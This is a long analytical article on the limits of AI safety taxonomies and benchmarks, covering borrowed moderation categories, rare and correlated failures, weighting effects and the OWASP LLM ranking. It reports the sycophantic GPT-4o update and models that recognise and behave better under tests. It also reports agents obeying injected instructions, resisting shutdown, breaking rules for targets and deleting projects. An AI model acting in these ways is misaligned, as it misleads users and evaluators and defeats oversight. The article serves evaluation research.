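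"Hallucination" is also a poor label because researchers define it so differently. One severity scale that Basu and Huynh describe puts the omission of a disease in its worst class of hallucination, whereas Asgari and colleagues count omissions separately from hallucinations. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, warns that reported rates vary with such definitions. A hospital choosing between two scribes with advertised hallucination rates of 2% would need to ask both suppliers what they counted.

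## Which assumptions do these catalogs share that AI systems do not meet?

Lists of software flaws, attack techniques and medical errors rest on four assumptions that usually hold in their own fields: someone can trace a harm to a single defect or act, a hazard is either present or absent, different workers mostly make different mistakes, and what happens in a test also happens in use. AI systems can break all four. The effects are easiest to see in another borrowed catalog, the rules that social media companies use to decide which posts to remove, because many chatbot tests take their categories from those rules.

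### Rules written for posts

*A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020) combines the published rules of six platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, with a human rights treaty and advice from civil society groups and health experts. Its definitions are meant for both human moderators and software to apply. Each category describes something a moderator can find in a piece of text, such as a threat of violence or a stranger's home address. This suits social media, where deleting a threat and reporting its author deals with most of the problem.

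Chatbot developers also needed filters and tests. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, reviewed the resulting taxonomies of AI harm and found that many drew heavily on social media work, including the typology by Banko and colleagues. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model* describes how some early chatbot filters also relied on existing moderation systems not designed for long, complex conversations.

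AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, including hate, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. An evaluator sends the chatbot one prompt and checks whether its one response breaks the rules for the category being tested. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AILuminate* that this method leaves out hazards that emerge over a long dialogue and the cumulative effects of repeated use.

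Moderators also know that context matters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) groups messages from the gaming platform into 50-line conversations, because the same message can be harmless in one conversation and part of an adult's grooming of a child in another. But the study still looks for something unsafe that one person wrote to another.

### Harm without a harmful message

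CWE, ATT&CK and the medication error index all rely on tracing harm to a single defect or act, although CWE also has entries for chains of weaknesses. This approach works well for SQL injection, a stolen password or a chatbot's recipe for a bomb.

Judging each message on its own works badly for advice that does harm by repetition. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an eating-disorder support chatbot that its operators suspended after users reported repeated recommendations to lose weight, restrict calories and weigh themselves often. The chatbot followed fixed rules and was not a language model, but the same difficulty arises with language models. A message about counting calories breaks no platform's rules and would be reasonable advice for many people. To recognize the harm, a moderator would have to know who was reading the message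 and how often they had read something similar.

Conversation length can also change what a model does. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chats from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. A tested model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and another model graded its next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with short excerpts and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added.

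The tested model's replies never went back into the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have steered the user over several weeks. The grader also agreed with human labels only about 78% of the time. But the comparison shows that a test with short excerpts can understate a failure even when the test has the right category for it.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example of a similar problem, in which a chatbot correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, offers an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. This estimate is consistent with the results from Moore and colleagues, who tested different models and required them to actively discourage self-harm.

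Sometimes the model writes nothing objectionable. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. A chatbot that only helps with the homework breaks no content rule.

Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks and could classify 144 of the definitions. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own condition or the effect on the user. None covers a user who reveals that another person is hurting them. "Child abuse" appears repeatedly, but as something the model must not encourage or depict. Nearly all of the 15 come from newer tests about children and young people, and several of those tests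 cover emotional dependence on the AI, so evaluators have begun to write categories that moderation rules lack.

Giving a filter the whole conversation doesn't necessarily help. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation systems on transcripts of counselling by people. OpenAI's system caught 9% of the harmful therapist replies, Google's 3% and Meta's 34%. But Meta's system also flagged about 33% of the harmless replies, as calculated from the published accuracy, so it did barely better than chance. Most of its flags came from a category that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Giving such advice is part of a therapist's job, though the rule may be sensible for a general chatbot.

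### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

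OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, so they shared ATT&CK's assumption of an adversary.

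The cause was also hard to trace to one defect. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that these changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is harsher and treats the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early.

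OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. In October 2025, it said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It then ran the new tests on a model it had already released, and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies.

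| Test category | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| The 11 older categories | 65.3% to 93.3% | 70.6% to 95.9% |

The August model scored worse in both new categories than in any of the older ones, and nobody had these scores when OpenAI released it. The model failed less often in ordinary use than the scores suggest, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

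OpenAI did not blame categories inherited from social media for any of this, and its account gives little reason to. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it, but it had not tested for sycophancy. But an evaluator who relied only on moderation rules would have no reason to test for flattery, because compliments don't break those rules. None of AILuminate's 12 hazards covers flattery either.

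### A failure that happens one time in a hundred

Yes-or-no categories work for finished programs and past incidents, because a program either contains an SQL injection flaw or doesn't, and an attacker either used a stolen password or didn't. They also work for a post, because its text stays the same each time a moderator reads it.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and its failure rate can change with the wording. In the Copilot experiments, the same request produced code that was almost never flawed or almost always flawed, depending on what else was in the file. Longpre and colleagues warn that results vary dramatically with prompt format, such as whether the prompt includes worked examples. An evaluator who tests for a hazard a few times and marks it "absent" may have missed it by chance.

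Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations of a certain kind, and an evaluator tests ten of them. Each has a 99% chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The table gives the chance of seeing no failure for longer tests and for a rarer failure.

| Number of tries | Failure rate of 1% | Failure rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
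| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 5% |

These figures assume that each try is a separate random draw from real conversations. Repeating one prompt can be much less informative. If a model always fails on 1 wording in 100 and never on the others, an evaluator who picks one wording at random and repeats it ten times will miss the failure 99% of the time. Trying ten different wordings once each lowers the chance of missing it to 90%.

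Rare failures matter because so many people use the same products. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users that spring, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. If the model responded badly to 1 in 100 of them, it would fail 7,500 people a week, but an evaluator who tried ten such conversations would probably see nothing wrong.

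### The same mistake for everyone

These catalogs assume, to different degrees, that one person's harmful acts or mistakes are independent of another's. On a social media platform with millions of authors, one person's abusive post is little help in predicting what the next person will write. Hospitals employ many people, so a safety officer can usually treat two nurses' mistakes as unrelated. The assumption is never quite true, since doctors read the same textbooks and nurses can misread the same confusing label, but classifications of medical error still depend on it whenever someone files each error separately. Software catalogs depend on it much less, because a CVE record names a product and everyone who runs the affected version has the flaw.

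When one model does the work of many people, the same mistake can appear throughout that work, as when one system misdescribed the same heart medicine in three NHS patients' records. OpenAI's flattering update was a larger example. A moderator who labelled each flattering reply separately could have counted millions of errors, all from the one model OpenAI had to fix.

Shared mistakes also weaken safeguards that rely on a second opinion. Suppose two doctors each independently have a 1% chance of misjudging a dose. A patient who asks both has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting two wrong answers. If both doctors consult the same model, and its error comes from something it learned incorrectly, the chance stays close to 1 in 100. A similar problem could arise when one AI model grades another.

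Switching to another company's model may not help either. Egal and Taskin sent five invented messages, written as if from children, to six consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Specialists who interview children recommend asking an open question after a partial disclosure, but none of the 30 replies did. For the two messages that mentioned trouble at home only indirectly, every chatbot scored in the lower half of the scale. When a child reported abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, all six recognised the harm. Five messages are far too few to measure how strongly the chatbots' errors are related, but the pattern does not look like independent mistakes.

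One advantage of shared errors is that a single repair can reach everyone. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, faster than any hospital could retrain all its doctors.

### Models that can recognise a test

Scanning code for flaws doesn't change it, so evaluators who use CWE can safely assume that a program has the same flaws in the test as in the product. Moderators judge real posts, so they rarely need to make this assumption. A language model, however, receives a test as text, which may reveal that it is a test, so the model may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

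Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in six models whose internals researchers can inspect. They compared each model's internal activity with a prompt stating that it was talking to a real user and with one stating that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the difference to sort real chats from benchmark questions. On their measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, every model scored above 0.7 in at least one layer.

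Another AI model found no sign in at least 93.9% of the answers that the models were aware of being tested. The internal signal of test recognition also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test, so evaluators can't rule out recognition just because a model doesn't mention it.

A model that can tell tests from use might still behave the same in both, and it may tell them apart only because benchmark questions look unlike ordinary chats. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments on whether recognising a test affects behaviour. When OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research removed models' awareness of being tested, misbehaviour reliably increased. An Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved in tests misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising them.

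Interfering with a model's internal activity can have side effects, which might explain some of the extra misbehaviour. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interference made one model return empty answers. Still, evaluators already treat the problem as serious. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Anthropic's did when they took real companies' systems for part of an exercise.

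A longer list of hazards doesn't help when a model can tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves badly in 5% of ordinary conversations but well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises every test, evaluators will see no failures whether their list has ten entries or 10,000. They could add "behaves differently when tested" to the list, but they would then need a test for it that the model doesn't recognise. ATT&CK has for years had an entry on malicious programs that check whether they are in an analyst's test environment. The entry names the technique, but analysts still have to build an environment that such programs can't detect.

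### Lists without their methods

Safety engineers would find much of this familiar. Those who assess nuclear plants estimate how often parts fail and look for common causes that could disable several backups at once. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, draw on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson to argue that accidents result from failures in the design of a whole system. On this view, the old catalogs are fine, and the mistake is to borrow them without their methods.

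Longpre and colleagues found that people who build AI harm taxonomies typically define the categories first and then look for prompts to match, often with little data from real users. That produces a list of hazards but no estimate of how often each one happens. Some evaluators borrow methods as well as categories. Asgari and colleagues, for example, adapted a risk framework from medical devices to AI-written notes.

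Evaluators can also use the methods to anticipate problems with a new category. OpenAI compares its search for users in distress to screening for a rare disease. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a test that is right 99% of the time will flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one. Egal and Taskin expect the same problem with a filter for children who reveal abuse, because children often complain that a parent yelled at them. They want developers to measure how chatbots respond to such messages, but they don't propose an automatic detector.

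The older methods help much less with a model that recognises tests. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 tries can normally be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only if the tries resemble ordinary use. People also behave better when watched, so inspectors arrive unannounced. An AI evaluator can do the same only with a test that the model can't distinguish from a real conversation, and the standard benchmarks that Heidari and colleagues used don't seem to meet that condition.

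## How much does the choice of categories change the reported risk?

Evaluators usually combine their results into one score, which depends partly on how the catalog divides up the hazards. Suppose an evaluator tests two models for misuse (helping someone who intends harm) and for accidents (causing harm that nobody intended). Model A fails 10% of the misuse tests and 40% of the accident tests. Model B fails 30% and 10%. The evaluator averages the failure rates across categories, so each category counts equally.

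The catalog might have one category for each kind of hazard, or it might split misuse into four categories, such as fraud, hacking, weapons and harassment. In this table, each model fails at the same rate in all categories created by the same split.

| Catalog | Weight on misuse | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misuse category, one accident category | 50% | 25% | 20% | B |
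| Four misuse categories, one accident category | 80% | 16% | 26% | A |
| One misuse category, four accident categories | 20% | 34% | 14% | B |

Neither model's behaviour changes from row to row. If misuse has a share *w* of the weight, A scores 40 − 30*w* and B scores 10 + 20*w*, so A looks safer whenever *w* is above 60%. Splitting misuse into two categories is enough to make A look safer, with a score of 20% against B's 23%.

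People tend to create more categories for the parts of a subject they have studied most, and an evaluator who borrows their catalog also borrows that emphasis, even if nobody intends it. For example, adding a single accident category to ATT&CK's 15 tactics and averaging all 16 would give accidents about 6% of the weight.

Averaging over tests instead of categories doesn't solve the problem, because each hazard's weight then depends on how many tests somebody wrote for it. A better method is to weight by how often each situation arises and how much harm a failure does. Suppose that in a million conversations, 1,000 people attempt misuse and 50,000 ask for something that could cause an accident. Model A fails 100 times on misuse and 20,000 times on accidents, and model B fails 300 and 5,000 times. B looks much safer because it has far fewer failures in total. But if one misuse failure does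 as much harm as 100 accident failures, A's total harm is 30,000 units and B's is 35,000, so A looks safer again. The two models tie when the ratio is 75, and few evaluators could say with confidence whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

The same difficulty arises with refusals. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that permissive models score better when most of the test requests are safe, and cautious models score better when most are unsafe. Combining needless refusals and harmful answers into one error score also means deciding how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

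### How easily real rankings change

*BenchScope* (2026) measured how weights affect a real ranking that combines six tests of general ability. The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights, and a different model took first place in 38% of them. Twenty-three models came first at least once. Many of those weights were extreme, but even with nearly equal weights, the winner changed 12% of the time.

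The choice of tests affected the ranking more than their weights did. The best set of four tests closely reproduced the ranking from all six, but the worst set was much less accurate. Two of the six tests had a correlation of 0.96, so including both counted one ability twice, much as splitting misuse into separate categories counts it more than once.

These tests measured general ability, not safety, and the ranking included thousands of models, many of them presumably very close together. A ranking of six models with large differences would be more stable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a smaller comparison, also of general ability, in which the median model ranked five places higher in its best subject than in its worst, a difference that an overall score hides.

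### Experts and incidents rank the same risks differently

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks its categories by risk. The 2025 list was based on expert opinion alone. For the 2026 edition, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the experts' ranking with records of real incidents.

Lambros and Wilson started with 20 candidate risks. About 29 practitioners scored each risk for importance, which gave one ranking. For the other ranking, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 got a usable label. Of the labelled incidents, 6,297 came from three public registers of software vulnerabilities, including CVE, and 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. They counted the incidents under each risk and adjusted the counts for labelling errors.

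The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a weighted kappa of 0.20. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters achieve. Suppose two people each sort 20 risks into ten "high" and ten "low", and they agree on 12, or 60%. Guessing would give 50%, so they have achieved 10 of the 50 percentage points available above chance, and kappa is 0.20. Weighted kappa also counts small disagreements less than large ones, so ranking a risk third instead of second lowers kappa much less than ranking it fifteenth.

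The 90% interval for the kappa runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderate. The interval is wide because Lambros and Wilson could compare only 17 of the 20 risks and most of the ranks based on incidents are very uncertain.

The table shows the five largest disagreements, with the researchers' explanations. Ranks run from 1 to 20, and the brackets give 90% intervals.

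| Risk | Experts | Incidents | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) | developers defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public |
| Poisoning an agent's long-term memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) | the threat is too new to have left many records |
| Exploiting the interface between models and tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) | the threat is too new to have left many records |
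| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) | the incidents include many deepfakes, which experts may not see as a flaw in a language model |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 (3–15) | a broad definition takes in deepfakes and disinformation |

The official OWASP report also gives this explanation for prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it argues that the public count understates the risk because teams already spend substantial sums defending against attacks. Lambros offers a different explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). A CVE record describes a flaw in a particular version of a product, but a model that follows instructions from a malicious web page may have no faulty version and no patch. He concludes that the low kappa is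 due to the categories rather than the experts.

If defences work, successful attacks really are uncommon, and a company should keep paying for the defences. If the registers have no suitable place for the attacks, successful ones may be common but uncounted. Shifat and colleagues labelled the same GitHub advisories under both OWASP's and CWE's categories and found far more prompt injection under OWASP's, which is some evidence for the second explanation. But those advisories were public records, so they can't show how many attacks nobody reported.

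The rankings also measure different things, so they could disagree even if both were perfectly accurate. The practitioners scored importance, which presumably includes how bad an incident would be, while the other ranking is based on how often incidents happen.

### How the labels change the counts

Lambros and Wilson used language models to sort 6,639 incidents into categories. The precision of the labels, or the share that were correct, was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the databases that many AI products search, where text is stored as numbers.

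A classifier also misses incidents that belong in a category, so Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to adjust for both missed and wrongly filed incidents. They write at one point that categories with low precision need large upward corrections. That seems to be a slip, since wrongly filed incidents inflate a count, and low precision alone would call for a downward one.

They checked precision only on records from the vulnerability registers and had to assume a value for the AIAAIC records. For most of the risks, they also assumed that the classifier had found only about 1% of the relevant incidents in the AIAAIC records. Dividing a count by 1% multiplies it by 100, so a few news stories about deepfakes can have a large effect on the ranking.

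Three language models voted on each incident and placed 2,394 (36%) out of scope, meaning that they fit none of the 20 risks. Many of these may be ordinary software flaws that Lambros and Wilson's keyword search caught because the record mentioned AI. Lambros and Wilson describe the out-of-scope incidents as real harms that involve no flaw in a language model, such as biased hiring tools and facial recognition errors, but most of them probably don't fit that description. AIAAIC supplied only 342 of the labelled incidents, so at least 2,052 of the out-of-scope ones must have come from the vulnerability registers.

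Including or excluding these out-of-scope incidents changes every percentage. A risk with 600 incidents would account for 9% of all 6,639 incidents, but 14% of the 4,245 that remain without them. Both figures are correct, and a reader can't compare two reports without knowing which total each one used.

The classifier behind the incident ranking never used the out-of-scope label and put every incident under one of the 20 risks, although in a set of 1,200 incidents that a person had checked, about 38% belonged under none. If 380 of 1,000 incidents fit no category and a classifier spreads them evenly over 20 categories, each category gains 19. A category with 200 real incidents rises to 219, which is a small change, but one with 10 rises to 29 and looks almost three times as common as it is.

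The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Lambros and Wilson found that the classifier put too many incidents into a few crowded categories, including misinformation. If 190 of the 380 stray incidents landed in a category with 50 real ones, its count would rise to 240 and overtake a category with 200. Their statistical correction can't fully fix this, because it has no data to use when a classifier never assigns a label. If a catalog has no category for failures that don't fit the others, the classifier counts them as evidence of some other risk.

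Lambros and Wilson argue that these errors change the size of the counts but not the order of the risks. The classifier's ranking correlated at 0.92 with a ranking based on the 1,200 checked incidents. That is encouraging, but one reviewer made all the checks. Before seeing the models' votes, the reviewer disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus in only 553 cases (46%), so the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least 340 cases. The models may have been right in those cases, but their votes may also have anchored the reviewer, as may have happened to the clinician in the NHS study.

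### How much the weights decided

The 2026 ranking gives the practitioners' vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. A simplified calculation with ranks shows how much this matters. Prompt injection, ranked 1st and 12th, averages 3.75 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12), and misinformation, ranked 13th and 2nd, averages 10.25. Swapping the weights gives 9.25 and 4.75, which puts misinformation well ahead. In this version, prompt injection leads as long as the vote has more than about 45% of the weight. (Lambros and Wilson blended scores rather than ranks, so their own threshold would differ.)

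They defend the 75% by saying that the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus and that the incident data is noisy. This is reasonable, particularly for new threats that have not had time to cause many incidents. But the 75% also means that the data could hardly have contradicted the experts about the top of the list.

They call the expert ranking robust because no stronger classifier changed the result. They tried four models from 2024 and 2025, and none beat the original classifier. This is good evidence that the incident ranking doesn't depend on one classifier, but it isn't evidence that the experts are right. All the classifiers had to use the same 20 categories, so the comparison couldn't reveal a fault in the categories.

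Wilson founded the list and Lambros helps lead it, so both researchers have a stake in it. They disclose this, describe the work as exploratory and say that it needs independent reviewers. They have published the labels, including the reviewer's judgements before and after seeing the votes, so an outsider could repeat the analysis with different weights or merge categories that overlap. For example, a political deepfake could count as misinformation, as use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack through images that gets past a safety filter. Merging those three risks would remove some of the disagreement between labels but create a very broad category.

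### What tests of agents concentrate on

Tests of AI agents are also uneven in what they emphasize. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and classifies each by where the danger comes from.

| Source of the danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Something in the agent's surroundings, such as a malicious web page | 13 |
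| Other agents | 9 |
| The task or its incentives, such as a sales target that rewards breaking a rule | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the field favours outside attacks and interactions between agents over failures that arise in the agent itself. The evidence supports this, but the size of the imbalance depends on how the benchmarks are grouped. Users and surroundings account for 17 benchmarks, and the agent's own tendencies account for 6. Adding the benchmarks with several agents to the first group makes the comparison 26 to 6. The 8 benchmarks about incentives could reasonably join the 6, because no attacker is involved when an agent breaks a rule to meet a sales target. Without the multi-agent benchmarks, the comparison is then 17 to 14.

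The coding-agent failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, such as deleted projects and ignored instructions, happened in ordinary use without an attacker. An average over all 40 benchmarks would therefore give little weight to some of the failures that users report most. It would also give almost no weight to robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request. Seven of the benchmarks touch on robustness, but none has it as a main subject.

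### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues then compared 12 models from 2025 and 2026 on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench, which some of the same researchers helped create, tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. The table shows results for five of the models, and higher percentages are worse.

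| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

A buyer who looked only at AgentDojo would choose Grok 4.20, which did worst of all on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench.

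Li and colleagues measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W. They added up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. When the benchmarks agree, the safest models have low totals and the least safe have high ones, so the totals are more spread out than when the benchmarks disagree. W is the spread of the totals as a share of the largest possible spread, so it is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same total.

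Random rankings rarely give a W of exactly 0, because some models do well or badly several times by luck. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the average W for *m* unrelated rankings as 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for four. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10, below the chance average. This corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of rankings ((4 × 0.10 − 1) ÷ 3). The p-value was 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high about 94% of the time.

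Li and colleagues say this is consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent kinds of safety. It is, but with so little data, the calculation could easily miss real agreement between them. It covers only 11 models, because Llama 4 Maverick did not complete AgentHarm. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 scored 0% and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one test in 50, so that benchmark provides almost no information about how the models rank.

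Ties also make W sensitive to how it is calculated. Recalculating it from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 instead of 0.10. That is still below the 0.25 expected by chance, so the conclusion doesn't change. But the finding that the rankings are unrelated depends heavily on AgentDojo. Without it, the other three benchmarks give a W of about 0.57, compared with 0.33 expected by chance, and a p-value of about 0.07. Much of this agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which did worst on all three.

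GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all obeyed the hidden instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues interpret the 100% rates as a real vulnerability in capable models that follow every instruction they read. That would not explain why the same models never obeyed the instructions on InjecAgent. Someone should read a sample of the transcripts from both benchmarks before relying on either figure.

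The category can't explain this gap, because it is the same for both benchmarks. They differ in their tasks, their tools and the wording of the attacker's instructions. The four benchmarks together differ in even more ways, including who or what grades the answers. Li and colleagues showed that the choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking, but their comparison can't show how much of that is due to categories.

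### Separating the categories from the grader

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of grading by keeping the categories and answers fixed and changing only the grader's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, which are divided into seven categories, once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every answer once with each of 12 prompts that defined harm in the same way but used different words. For example, one prompt addressed the grader as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another as a "seasoned content safety specialist".

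Depending on the wording of its prompt, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, while GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. A company could report the low DeepSeek figure and a critic the high one, even if both had used sensible prompts on the same answers.

The order of the models changed much less. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time and is 1 when they agree on every pair. The average was 0.89, which means that two prompts typically disagreed on about one of the 15 pairs that six models make. DeepSeek V3 was consistently the least safe and MiniMax M2 almost always the safest. The changes were mainly among the models in the middle, which had similar scores. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places particularly often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, so it scored its own answers as well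 as the others'.

The categories reacted very differently to the wording.

| Category | Requests | Largest change in harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 points |
| Other illegal activity | 65 | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0 points |

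Zhang suggests that the results for copyright vary so much because people can reasonably disagree about whether, say, a close paraphrase is harmful. The judge found no harmful answers in the harassment category with any prompt, so the consistent result there doesn't show that it would grade harmful answers consistently.

The effect of this disagreement on the overall rate depends on how many requests are in each category. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so a change of 39.6 points there moves the overall rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate varied by about 12 points, so most of that variation seems to come from copyright. Giving all seven categories equal weight would reduce copyright's contribution to about 6 points. Dropping copyright would make the score much steadier but would leave out a real legal risk.

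The effects of categories and graders can be separated, but they aren't independent. The grader's instructions affect the result more when a category is vague, and the more weight that category has, the more this changes the total. Zhang's study doesn't show which prompt is most accurate, because no person labelled the answers. In a second experiment with three different judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, but the prompts also differed between judges and may explain part of the fall.

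But changing the grader can't add a kind of failure that the catalog leaves out. All 12 prompts had the judge check whether an answer gave someone harmful information, and no rewording of that question would have made it count a failure to warn a patient. Counting those failures requires a new category, like the one for omissions in NOHARM, which kept a model that only gave reassurance from looking like the safest.

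### Who uses the figures, and what a score should state

Lambros and Wilson say organisations use OWASP's ranked list to decide which risks get a safeguard, a test or a line in an audit. OWASP (2026) offers the list to developers, software architects and security teams, among others, and counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, said that excessive agency's rise to third place shows businesses where to start.

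Lambros is more cautious about his own list. On RockCyber, he says rankings are a poor way to allocate money because they summarise someone else's circumstances. He would spend first where expert opinion and incident data agree, then adjust for the organisation's own exposure. This is sensible advice for a company that knows its own systems well, but a smaller one may have nothing better than the published order, so whoever publishes it should explain how certain it is. Lambros and Wilson partly do this by sorting the ten risks into three tiers and declining to rank the last four, although the official OWASP list gives each of those four a position.

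Li and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark report how severe the failures were, how often the agent refused harmless requests, and how much the results varied between runs. Zhang suggests publishing the exact prompt given to an AI judge and the range of scores from several wordings of it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* puts results for each category before any total, so that readers can apply their own weights. These details take more space than a single percentage, which busy readers will still want. The evaluator can report that percentage along with the weights, the number of tests in each category, the number of failures that fitted no category, and the point at which the ranking would change.

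For the invented models, a usable headline would be: "Model A failed 10% of misuse tests and 40% of accident tests. Model B failed 30% of misuse tests and 10% of accident tests. With equal weights, B is safer, with an average failure rate of 20% compared with 25% for A, but A is safer if misuse counts for more than 60% of the score." A bank worried about fraud and a hospital worried about mistakes could read that and choose different models.

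## How can evaluators find failures that their catalog leaves out?

Evaluators can study incidents, use the catalog's existing entries to imagine new hazards, write a better list, or give each failure several labels. They can also examine a model's behaviour without using a list.

### Imagining new hazards from old entries

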